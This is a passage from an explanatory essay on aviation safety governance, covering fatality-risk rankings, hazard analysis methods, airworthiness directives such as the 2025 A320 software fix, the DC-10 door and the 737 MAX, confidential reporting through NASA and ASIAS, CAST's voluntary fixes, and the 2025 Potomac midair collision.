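### Ranking by risk and by count

No authority can work on every entry at once. The NRC tried three ways of sorting its issues within about two years, according to its *Appendix G Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures*. It sorted them into four grades of importance in 1977, regrouped them by type in early 1978, and turned to risk assessment later that year.

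CAST ranks accident categories by *fatality risk*, the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight will die in an accident. If accident *i* kills *dᵢ* of the *nᵢ* people aboard, and there are *N* flights in all, then

fatality risk = (*d₁*/*n₁* + *d₂*/*n₂* + …) / *N*.

The sum in brackets is the number of "full planeloads" lost. A crash that kills all 20 people on a small aircraft adds 1 to it, while a crash that kills 100 of the 200 people on a larger one adds only 0.5, even though five times as many people died. The measure suits a passenger who wants to know how safe it is to board, but a government trying to minimise deaths might consider the second crash worse.

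ICAO's data for US airlines from 1987 to 2000 cover 77 accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft. Together, these accidents amounted to 43.9 full planeloads.

| Category | Accidents | Full planeloads |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 33 | 26.41 |
| Controlled flight into terrain | 11 | 8.54 |
| Loss of control on the ground | 10 | 1.23 |
| Turbulence | 3 | 0.03 |
| Midair collision | 2 | 1.22 |

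Controlled flight into terrain carried seven times the risk of loss of control on the ground, even though the two happened about equally often. The risks differ because people usually survive when an aircraft slides off a runway. Two midair collisions carried as much risk as ten losses of control on the ground.

The FAA publishes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's (CAST's) chart for more recent years, the *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto*. It covers 65 accidents, with deaths equivalent to only 13.9 full planeloads. On average, about a fifth of the people aboard died in each accident, compared with more than half in the earlier period. Most of the newer accidents killed few people or none, so a ranking by number of accidents would largely reflect damage to aircraft. The first three bars on the chart are failures of components other than engines, loss of control in flight, and controlled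 flight into terrain. These carried the most risk if the bars run from largest to smallest, as is usual in a Pareto chart.

The gap widens when the data include less severe accidents. Evans counted 97 accidents at US airlines over thirty years in which an aircraft touched the runway abnormally, for example by landing too hard. None of these killed anyone, while the nine cases of controlled flight into terrain killed 327 people. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists turbulence as the most common type of airliner accident worldwide from 2020 to 2024, with an average of 22.6 a year, although it had contributed almost nothing to fatality risk in the US data. An airline therefore has good reason to work on turbulence if it wants fewer injured cabin crew, but should probably work on other hazards if it wants fewer deaths.

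The number of accidents and the risk of death can also move in opposite directions from one year to the next. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recorded 54 accidents in 2024 and 51 in 2025, but its measure of fatality risk rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. A single accident is enough to move the global figure (IATA, 2026). According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, there were no accidents from loss of control in flight in 2025, and tail strikes were among the most common types. A hazard list based on that year alone would put tail strikes near the top and leave out loss of control in flight, which has historically been one of the leading causes of death.

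Using 23 years of data solves this problem but does not help with even rarer accidents. Midair collision does not appear on CAST's 2000–2022 chart. The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport killed everyone aboard the airliner. That is one full planeload, or about 7 per cent of the total for those 23 years. The taxonomy already included midair collision, but a ranking built only from accidents leaves out near misses, such as the close calls that pilots and controllers had long reported near the airport. ICAO reports that officials in the Asia-Pacific region have tried to use such evidence by matching airspace monitoring data to the taxonomy's categories to study the risk of midair collision. The omission matters because US airlines and the FAA have used the fatality ranking to choose which voluntary fixes to work on.

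### What lists miss

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case against relying on lists of failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in complex systems happen when parts that all work as specified interact in a way nobody planned for. Engineers therefore cannot show that a system is safe by listing how each part might fail. One of her examples is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the software took this for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The signal was normal for legs of that design, and the software did what its specification required.

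Something similar could happen in the packing cell. Suppose a worker takes the key and the arm stops as intended. The conveyor's controller treats the stopped arm as a blockage and reverses the belt to clear it, which drags in the worker's hand. No part has failed, and the engineers who tested the key would have seen nothing wrong.

ISO 12100 includes being drawn in or trapped, so the hazard was on the list from the start, but that entry would not have led anyone to the conveyor's software. A list can cover nearly every outcome if its entries are general enough, and the aviation taxonomy has a category for everything else. Causes are far more numerous, and many exist only in one particular combination of machines. Leveson's criticism is therefore much stronger against lists of causes than against lists of outcomes.

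Her own method, STPA, starts from outcomes. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. For each command, they then ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. An analyst applying the second question to the conveyor would ask when reversing the belt could hurt someone. STPA also relies on a list, but its list is made up of these four questions about interactions.

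Studies comparing hazard analysis methods suggest that no single method finds every hazard. Potts and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day to identify risks at a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. One used structured "what if" questions with prompts, and the other worked through possible failures at each step of the clinic's process. The first identified 61 risks and the second 72, but each found fewer than half of the risks the other found. Their findings also overlapped little with the risks the clinic already knew about from investigations and staff interviews.

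These numbers give a rough estimate of how many risks both workshops missed. They had at most 30 risks in common, so together they found at least 103. If each risk was equally likely to come up and the workshops were independent, the true total would be at least 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146, and neither workshop would have found some 40 of them. The assumptions are shaky, because obvious risks are easier to find and people may describe the same risk in different ways. Still, the low overlap makes it unlikely that either list was close to complete.

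The evidence that Leveson's method, STPA, does better is mixed. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019) applied STPA and a traditional analysis of component failures to the same collision-avoidance system for cars, and found that the two gave similar results. This comparison covered only one system, and neither study tested a fixed checklist against a completely open-ended analysis. The studies support using more than one method, but do not show how much a checklist alone would miss.

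People who write hazard lists mostly accept this and present them as a minimum. *Hazard Taxonomy Examples*, from a group of aviation regulators called the Safety Management International Collaboration Group, calls its categories basic and recommends using other sources as well. MIL-STD-882E follows the preliminary list with analyses of each subsystem and then of the whole system, and both require the contractor to look for previously unidentified hazards. The whole-system analysis specifically includes interactions between subsystems and new hazards that a mitigation may have introduced, so it ought to catch the reversing conveyor.

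This answers Leveson well if someone does the later work. Under the American standard, a contractor must always identify hazards systematically, but the preliminary list and the later analyses are separate tasks that apply only if the contract names them. A customer can therefore order the list without the analyses that look for hazards missing from it.

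## How does a compulsory fix reach every aircraft?

Some hazards are discovered only after a manufacturer has sold thousands of aircraft to airlines in dozens of countries. Regulators then issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft of a type. eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, which is American law, calls directives "legally enforceable rules". An airline that ignores one commits a new violation every time it flies the aircraft, according to eCFR's *What if I operate an aircraft or use a product*. By comparison, United's notice about the Dulles approach was not binding on anyone outside United.

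### From a defect report to a legal order

The process usually begins when a crew or a mechanic notices a defect. American airlines must report certain defects to the FAA, and they have 96 hours after the end of each day to send in that day's reports. Manufacturers have 24 hours, under a rule printed by the US government's printer (GPO, 2014) and quoted by a trade association of repair stations (ARSA, 2023). But the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer has determined that a reportable failure occurred, so it can take weeks to decide without being late. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* has manufacturers investigate an event before they decide whether to report it. The American rule also exempts aircraft built by foreign manufacturers. According to EASA, the EU gives independent mechanics, and owners who maintain their own aircraft, 72 hours to tell both the national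 authority and the company that holds the design approval.

If the manufacturer decides that aircraft need to be inspected or altered, it publishes a *service bulletin* with instructions. Airlines can generally choose whether to follow it. The aviation authority of the country where the aircraft was designed then considers whether the defect is unsafe and likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. If so, it issues a compulsory directive, which typically uses the manufacturer's technical instructions and adds a deadline. Authorities normally publish a draft for comment first, but they can skip this in an emergency.

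A directive from one country has no automatic force in most others. Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets out how countries share and act on safety information. Under ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014), a country that registers an aircraft must tell the country of design, so that the latter knows where to send safety information. The country of registration must either adopt what it receives or assess it and take appropriate action, so it may depart from the original directive but not ignore it.

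Service bulletins fall outside this duty. Brazil complained about the resulting confusion in *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), a paper for ICAO's assembly. According to the paper, countries often make manufacturers' bulletins compulsory under their own rules, although manufacturers supply them on commercial terms. A country can therefore order its airlines to follow instructions that no government is obliged to send.

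| Step | Who acts | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Report the defect | US airline | Within 96 hours of the end of the day concerned |
| Report the defect | US manufacturer | Within 24 hours of determining that it occurred |
| Publish a service bulletin | Manufacturer | No set number of days |
| Issue a directive | Authority of the country of design | No set number of days; the same day as the bulletin in an emergency |
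| Adopt or assess the directive | Authority of each country of registration | No set number of days |
| Carry out the work | Airline or other operator | The deadline in the directive, which may be "before next flight" |
| Record the work | Airline or other operator | On completion |

Under American rules, the record for each aircraft must include the directive's number and date, how the operator complied and, if the work must be repeated, when it is next due. The record goes with the aircraft when it is sold. Operators must also keep the aircraft in compliance after the work is done. Members of a working group had questioned how far this obligation extends, according to an FAA document on GovInfo. The rules quoted in the document apply to anyone who "operates" an aircraft that does not meet a directive, so an airline that fits the right part and later swaps it for the old one is in violation.

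### The A320 software of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air and clear weather. The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account as republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

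JetBlue's mechanics traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue named the faulty unit in a defect report to the FAA, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The mechanics replaced the unit, and the new one passed its tests, AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported on 5 November.

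JetBlue's own problem was now solved. Without further investigation, people would have attributed the event to one faulty computer, much as United had attributed its near miss to one crew's misreading. But the NTSB had opened an investigation the day after the flight. It sent the computers to their manufacturer, Thales, in France, where NTSB investigators watched the examination. Airbus, which had designed the whole flight-control system, made its own assessment and found a concern with the design of the ELAC software. A design fault could affect every aircraft with the same software.

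Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. It did not name the flight involved, but Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in Bloomberg that it was a JetBlue flight. That day Airbus sent airlines an urgent bulletin called an Alert Operators Transmission, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives. EASA's took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Vydání Emergency EASA AD 2025-0268-E na letadla A319, A320 a 321* (Czech CAA, 2025).

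Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight after that time. The only exception was for up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency order, explains that the fix was urgent because, in the worst case, the elevators could move without command and overload the aircraft's structure.

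The fix was to replace the suspect software version, L104, with an earlier one, L103+. ch-aviation, an airline news service, reported that this took a few hours at most and that mechanics could do it between flights, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. It also said that nobody had grounded the A320 as a type, but FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* calls the episode a mass grounding. Both descriptions are fair, because each affected aircraft was barred from carrying passengers until it had been worked on, while the rest of the fleet kept flying.

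About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. On 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change, so airlines had dealt with at least 98 per cent of the 6,000. EASA's order did not require airlines to report when they had finished, so officials would have had to check the airlines' records to confirm Airbus's figure.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) shows how a second country can adopt a fix with very little duplicated work. The FAA incorporated EASA's directive by reference and listed only the differences, such as leaving out one model it had never certified. The American order also took effect as soon as an owner received it, which could be a day before the European deadline. The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the change. It allowed three hours of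 labour at $85 an hour for each of those 550, or $140,250 in total. That total excludes parts, for which the FAA had no figures, and cancelled flights, which probably cost the airlines far more than the labour.

The work took about three days, but the order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight. Airlines flew with the software throughout that time because nobody yet knew it was suspect. Distributing the fix faster could have saved very little time compared with diagnosing the fault faster, which could have saved weeks. A month is not obviously slow, though, for finding a design fault behind a movement that lasted five seconds.

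The diagnosis was still incomplete when the order went out. EASA described a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention solar radiation in its reasons for the directive. In its account, the NTSB is equally cautious about the cause and describes the investigation as still open. The authorities could act on a suspicion because L103+ already existed and airlines had flown with it. Going back to it would be safe even if the radiation theory was wrong, provided that the fault was new in L104.

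To keep the old problem from returning, EASA also banned airlines from reinstalling L104 on the corrected aircraft and from altering any other A320 in a way that would bring it into the affected group. In December Airbus published ordinary service bulletins with permanent instructions. EASA consulted on a revised directive in April 2026 and issued it on 8 July, with clearer definitions and a requirement to amend the flight manual.

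### The DC-10 cargo door

The FAA had a chance to use the same power in 1972. On 12 June, an American Airlines McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had just left Detroit when its rear cargo door blew open over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor, which carried the control cables to the tail. Some of the cables survived, and the crew landed the plane with no deaths.

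The door opened outwards, so hooks had to hold it shut against the pressure inside. When a ground worker pulled down an outside handle, pins were supposed to slide behind the hooks and lock them. If the hooks had not closed fully, the pins could not move, but a strong worker could still force the handle down by bending the linkage behind it. The door then looked locked from outside, and the warning light in the cockpit went out.

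The NTSB recommended redesigning the lock so that nobody could close the handle unless the pins were in place, and adding vents between the cabin and the hold so that a lost door would not break the floor. FAA staff in California began to draft a directive, but the head of the FAA agreed with the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division that the company would issue service bulletins instead. The bulletins covered better wiring for the motor that drove the hooks, a small window through which workers could check a pin, and a support plate that made the handle much harder to force, but they included nothing to protect the floor.

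On 3 March 1974 the same type of door came off another DC-10, Turkish Airlines Flight 981, shortly after it left Paris. The aircraft was nearly full, the floor collapsed, and the crew lost control of the tail. All 346 people aboard died. The FAA then made the changes to the door compulsory and later required manufacturers to protect the floors of wide-bodied aircraft.

A directive in 1972 would have been better than a private agreement, but it might not have saved the Turkish DC-10. The aircraft was still at the factory when Douglas published the bulletin about the support plate. Factory inspectors stamped records stating that the plate had been fitted, but it had not. Someone had also misadjusted the pins, which made the handle easier to force. An airline or authority that checked compliance only on paper would have found no problem. A directive would have helped only if it had led somebody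 to inspect the door mechanism itself, which is more likely when an airline is legally responsible for the result.

The bulletins also relied heavily on the person closing the door. Even with the plate missing, a worker who looked through the window and understood what he saw could have noticed that the pin was out of place. The NTSB's proposal would have made the door safe whether or not he looked. A directive that only made the bulletins mandatory would have enforced the weaker fix.

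### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On this flight the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It gave airlines three days to amend the flight manual. The new text described the symptoms and told pilots to follow an existing procedure, which included switching off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail. The directive did not change the software. The US military's ranking of mitigations places instructions like these at the bottom.

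Boeing began work on new software. In December the FAA estimated in an internal assessment that, without a correction, the fault would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the working lives of a fleet that might reach 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time. If the accidents were spread evenly over 40 years of service, the chance of a crash among those aircraft in any four months would be about 1 per cent. An official who believed the estimate could have thought it reasonable to leave the aircraft in service until the software was ready.

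On 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, and 157 people died. The pilots knew of the procedure and switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian report concentrated on the software, and the NTSB objected that it paid too little attention to how the pilots handled speed and thrust. However much the crew contributed, the FAA's fix depended on pilots doing several things correctly within seconds, which made this kind of failure foreseeable.

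The first directive reached airlines around the world within days, and there is little sign that they ignored it. Complete compliance records would have shown no problem with the fleet, even though every aircraft still had the hazard. The FAA grounded the type on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event.

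### What a directive depends on

Authorities first need to know which aircraft are affected and who operates them. Registers list the owners, so the FAA could send its A320 order directly to every known American owner. But registers don't show which software version each aircraft's computers are running, so Airbus had to define the affected configurations in its alert, which it revised twice by the end of the following day. Without these definitions, the FAA would have had to ground 2,007 aircraft to be sure of catching the roughly 550 that might have the problem. McDonnell Douglas knew where every DC-10 was, but its record of the work done on one of them was false.

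Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole design. JetBlue could replace a computer but could not change its software, and Thales knew the computer better than the rest of the aircraft. Airbus could connect the two and write one set of instructions for everybody. The responsible company also needs its suppliers to tell it about hazards. Two weeks after the Windsor incident, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage and doors, warned his managers that cargo doors would come open again and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair did not pass the warning on, partly because it feared having to pay for the changes.

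A directive applies only to particular designs, so an order about the A320 does not cover another manufacturer's aircraft with a similar weakness. In its directive, EASA invites reports of similar faults in parts that the directive does not cover, but someone must then investigate those separately. For hazards that affect different designs, authorities can impose a general equipment rule, as the FAA did with ground proximity warning systems, or the industry can agree on voluntary safety enhancements. AI developers would probably face the same limit on directives, because each builds its own models.

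Finally, an authority must be able to ground the aircraft, and be willing to do so before the cause is certain. This was fairly easy with the A320, because most operators could comply within hours. Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to restore on the MAX, and removing the software altogether would have needed its own approval. The FAA therefore had to choose between an interim procedure and a grounding of unknown length, which eventually lasted 20 months. It had the legal power to ground the fleet in November 2018. So did every country with a 737 MAX on its register, because ICAO's rules allow each of them to go further than the country of design. However, none of them kept the aircraft grounded before the second crash.

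## How do competing airlines pool reports and agree on fixes?

In the United States, flight crews and controllers send confidential reports to NASA and to their employers. A contractor pools many of these reports with recorded flight data, and a joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies chooses fixes. Airworthiness directives correct aircraft, but some hazards lie elsewhere. In the 1974 crash near Dulles, the aircraft was working, but the pilots and controllers understood a clearance differently. An industry needs people to admit mistakes so that it can find hazards like this, and it often needs rival companies to change their training or procedures voluntarily to remove them.

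### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, five months after the TWA crash. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided that the programme would work better if somebody else received the reports, and it signed an agreement with NASA that August. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA still funds, opened in April 1976. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, and it doesn't compete with any airline. It is therefore a *trusted third party*, a body that holds and analyses confidential reports and is neither a competitor nor an enforcer.

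In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, pilot Gabriel Accascina describes clipping the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. He reported the mistake because the report would go to NASA, which had no interest in blaming him, and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

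The immunity is narrower than pilots' stories sometimes suggest. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

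The FAA can also investigate a violation it learns about from another source. It promises only not to use the NASA report, or anything derived from it, for enforcement. Air traffic controllers covered by a separate FAA programme get their protection from that programme instead.

*De-identification* means removing from a report anything that would reveal the person or company involved. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff also destroy the original report once the coded version is in the database. The returned strip proves that the pilot met the ten-day limit, so the FAA can grant the waiver without reading the report. The exceptions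 are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,846 in February 2026, a little over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. It has received more than 2.3 million in total.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but when a report describes a continuing one, its analysts send a de-identified alert to whoever can act on it. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, one alert concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles that were hard to see in bad weather, and the airport promised to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway edge. Another concerned two charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that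 aircraft fly while waiting, and the FAA said it would correct the charts. NASA's briefing does not mention any later check that these changes were made.

The other reports are useful mainly when somebody searches them. NASA sorts every report into broad categories, but only some go through full analysis and into the public database. In an old interview with InvestigateWest, the system's director said the share was 20 per cent and blamed a budget that had not grown since 1997. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often an event happens, because it depends on who notices the event, who has time to report it and who wants the waiver.

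### Pooling the data of rival airlines

Airlines run their own reporting schemes under a model called the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report and decides what to correct. Many airlines also download data from their aircraft after flights to look for hard landings, unstable approaches and similar events. One airline's records may contain only two or three examples of a rare problem, too few to show a pattern.

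The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), launched in 2007, combines the records of many airlines. The airlines send their data to the MITRE Corporation, a contractor that acts as the trusted third party. MITRE removes identifying details, merges the data with radar, weather and airport records, and returns the results to the participants. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the programme. ASIAS had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Its data include radar tracks from more than 120 million flights and onboard data from more than 32 million.

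FAA regulations protect much of what the airlines contribute. Part 193 shields accepted crew reports from public disclosure, and the reporting programme's rules forbid employers to use them as grounds for discipline. Another regulation bars the FAA from using data from an approved flight-monitoring programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. ASIAS adds restrictions by agreement. Even the NTSB may request only information related to specific US airline accidents, needs the ASIAS executive board's approval for each request, and cannot publish what it receives until the board has reviewed it.

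PSA Airlines, a regional carrier that flies for American Airlines, told the NTSB how it used ASIAS. Its safety staff checked the dashboards every month to compare PSA's results with those of other carriers, and could request an analysis of pooled data on a particular subject. They could not look up what had happened on a named competitor's flight, and the data took three to six months to appear. PSA also attended InfoShare, an invitation-only meeting where airlines discuss safety problems in person. Despite the delay, the dashboards can show an airline that its unstable approaches are becoming more common than its rivals'. They are too slow to warn other airlines of a hazard like the one at Dulles, for which a meeting or a NASA alert would be far better suited.

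### From accident category to agreed fix

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which ranks accident categories by fatality risk, was set up to turn such knowledge into changes. It began after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, with 841 deaths, between July 1994 and January 1997. A White House commission then called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. In AeroSafety World (2007), Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part in CAST's work for more than a decade, describes the team's approach.

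Each member organisation sends senior officials with the authority to commit it to specific actions. Members may speak frankly in confidence, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. Participation is voluntary, but the group expects every member to support the fixes it agrees on.

CAST started with controlled flight into terrain, one of the three types of accident that killed the most people. An analysis team set out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accidents from several countries and noted everything that someone had done wrong or failed to do. For each problem, the team proposed possible fixes (106 in total) and scored how effective they would have been.

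A second team then assessed whether each candidate was feasible. It considered whether engineers could make it work, whether somebody could pay for it, whether it would fit into normal operations, whether the industry could finish it in time, whether the public would accept it, and whether it would need a long regulatory process. The candidates that did well on both effectiveness and feasibility became *safety enhancements*, fixes that airlines, manufacturers and the regulator agree to carry out voluntarily. Each has a plan listing who will do what, by when and at what estimated cost.

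| Accident category | Candidate fixes | Resulting projects |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | 106 | 8 |
| Approach and landing | 192 | 5 |
| Loss of control in flight | 292 | 11, in three groups |
| Turbulence | 30 | 4 |
| Runway incursions | 22 | 7 |

The teams rejected fewer candidates than the drop from the second column to the third suggests, because they merged many related ones into broader projects. Some projects were also much larger than others. For example, changing how manufacturers design cockpit displays takes longer than circulating a better procedure.

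CAST chose to work on turbulence because it caused more serious injuries than anything else, especially among flight attendants, although it had killed only four people in fifty years. In late 1999 an analysis team began studying every turbulence accident from 1983 to 1999, and it proposed 30 candidate fixes. A second team, created in January 2001, combined the best of them into four projects, including a set of best practices for avoiding turbulence. Work on the projects did not start until 2003.

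By 2007 CAST had a graph of turbulence accidents per million flight hours, and Matthews wrote that the projects, particularly those on best practices and procedures, appeared to have reduced them. The graph can't support a much stronger claim, because all the projects began within a few years of the measurement, the last point was an estimate from data up to mid-August, and the weather varies from year to year. Turbulence was still the most common type of airliner accident worldwide in the early 2020s, so the best practices did not come close to eliminating such accidents.

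### Did fatality risk fall by 83 per cent?

The best-known claim about CAST is that it helped cut the risk of dying on a US airline by 83 per cent in ten years. FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016), a two-page fact sheet, makes the claim three times with three different explanations and never shows the calculation. It first credits government and industry working together between 1998 and 2008, then says CAST achieved the reduction through cooperation and the open exchange of data, and finally credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

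The figure cannot be a simple comparison of 1998 with 2008, because no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline in 1998. The FAA must have used an average over several earlier years or an estimate from a model.

CAST did have such a model, and Matthews describes it. A measurement team gave each past accident *i* a severity weight *sᵢ*. It then estimated the share *eᵢ* of that accident's risk that the enhancements would remove, allowing for how far the industry had carried them out. In simplified form, the estimated reduction is

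(*s₁e₁* + *s₂e₂* + …) / (*s₁* + *s₂* + …).

Suppose three accidents had weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the team judged that the enhancements would remove 80, 60 and 20 per cent of their risk, respectively. The estimated reduction would be (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.02) / 1.6, or 70 per cent. Later accidents would not change this estimate.

In 2007 CAST estimated a 73 per cent reduction in risk, based on accidents from 1987 to 2000. This figure is a judgement about how many of those accidents the new measures would have prevented, although Matthews's article opens by presenting it as an actual fall in risk. There are two reasons to expect the estimate to be too high. The teams had studied many of the same accidents when designing the measures, so the measures should fit them well. The people who estimated the benefit also belonged to the organisation that had chosen the measures.

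The two sets of CAST data used earlier to compare accident categories allow a rough check of the FAA's claim against real accidents. US airlines lost the equivalent of 3.1 full planeloads a year from 1987 to 2000 and 0.6 a year from 2000 to 2022, a fall of 81 per cent. The periods share one year and do not match the FAA's dates, and the rates are per year rather than per flight, but a fall of about the size the FAA claims does seem to have happened.

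It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from CAST. Its loss-of-control analysis was not ready until December 2000, its turbulence projects started in 2003, and 25 of its 65 projects were still unfinished in October 2007. Any improvement in the first years of the decade must therefore have come largely from other sources. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft with newer types throughout the period, as they would have done without CAST.

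Terrain-warning equipment shows why credit is hard to divide among CAST, regulators and manufacturers. The warning systems that the FAA required in the 1970s measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they could warn too late of a steep mountain ahead. A newer kind compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. Manufacturers were already selling it when CAST was founded, and in August 1998, three months before CAST received its first terrain analysis, the FAA proposed to make it compulsory. The FAA issued the final rule in 2000 and gave airlines until 2005 to equip existing aircraft. CAST counts this equipment among its enhancements and probably helped to build support for the change, but a manufacturer developed the device and the FAA set the deadline.

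Countries that had no such team don't provide a clean control group, because many of them adopted the same fixes. By 2007, China had committed to 27 CAST enhancements, and more than 12,000 pilots had received training through a partner team in the Americas.

CAST's economic case depends on the same model. The team estimated the cost of its plan at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. Even if the enhancements saved only a quarter of that amount, they would have paid for themselves in a little over three years of full operation. It is therefore much safer to claim that CAST was worth doing than that it cut risk by 83 per cent.

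### The collision near Washington in 2025

CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. On 29 January 2025, a jet from PSA Airlines, which had been sending its data to ASIAS, was about to land at Reagan National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

The helicopter was using Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. The route's maximum altitude near the airport was 200 feet. A helicopter that followed the shoreline at that height would have passed about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal descent, and closer if it strayed towards the runway. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart, but several Army pilots told investigators they thought it did.

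In the days and weeks after the accident, ASIAS searched its data for the NTSB. Investigators later gathered what other systems held as well.

| Source | Period | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA, ASIAS |
| Collision-avoidance commands in airliners | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | Each airline for its own flights, ASIAS |
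| Pilots' reports to their airlines | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| NASA's public database | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| US Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | US Army |

Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine. Controllers may let a helicopter pass close to an airliner if the helicopter pilot can see the airliner and agrees to stay clear, but radar does not record whether this happened. In 85 encounters the aircraft came much closer, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. That is about two a month, or one for every 11,000 airline take-offs and landings, and all 85 involved an arriving aeroplane.

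The FAA and ASIAS had been monitoring collision risk across the country, but their analyses did not single out Reagan National. One reason is that they combined all the traffic at each airport, so encounters with helicopters were hidden among several hundred thousand ordinary flights. Another is that they relied on counts of commands from a system on airliners that first warns of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, commands the pilots to climb or descend. During descent, the system gives no commands below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms near airports, so the counts missed encounters at the height where helicopters crossed the approach. By this measure, Reagan National looked safer than most airports, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257.

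ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the runways, where aircraft were high enough to receive commands. The earlier warnings continue at lower altitudes and would have supplied some of the missing data, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them. The PSA crew received such a warning about 20 seconds before the collision, and no command followed.

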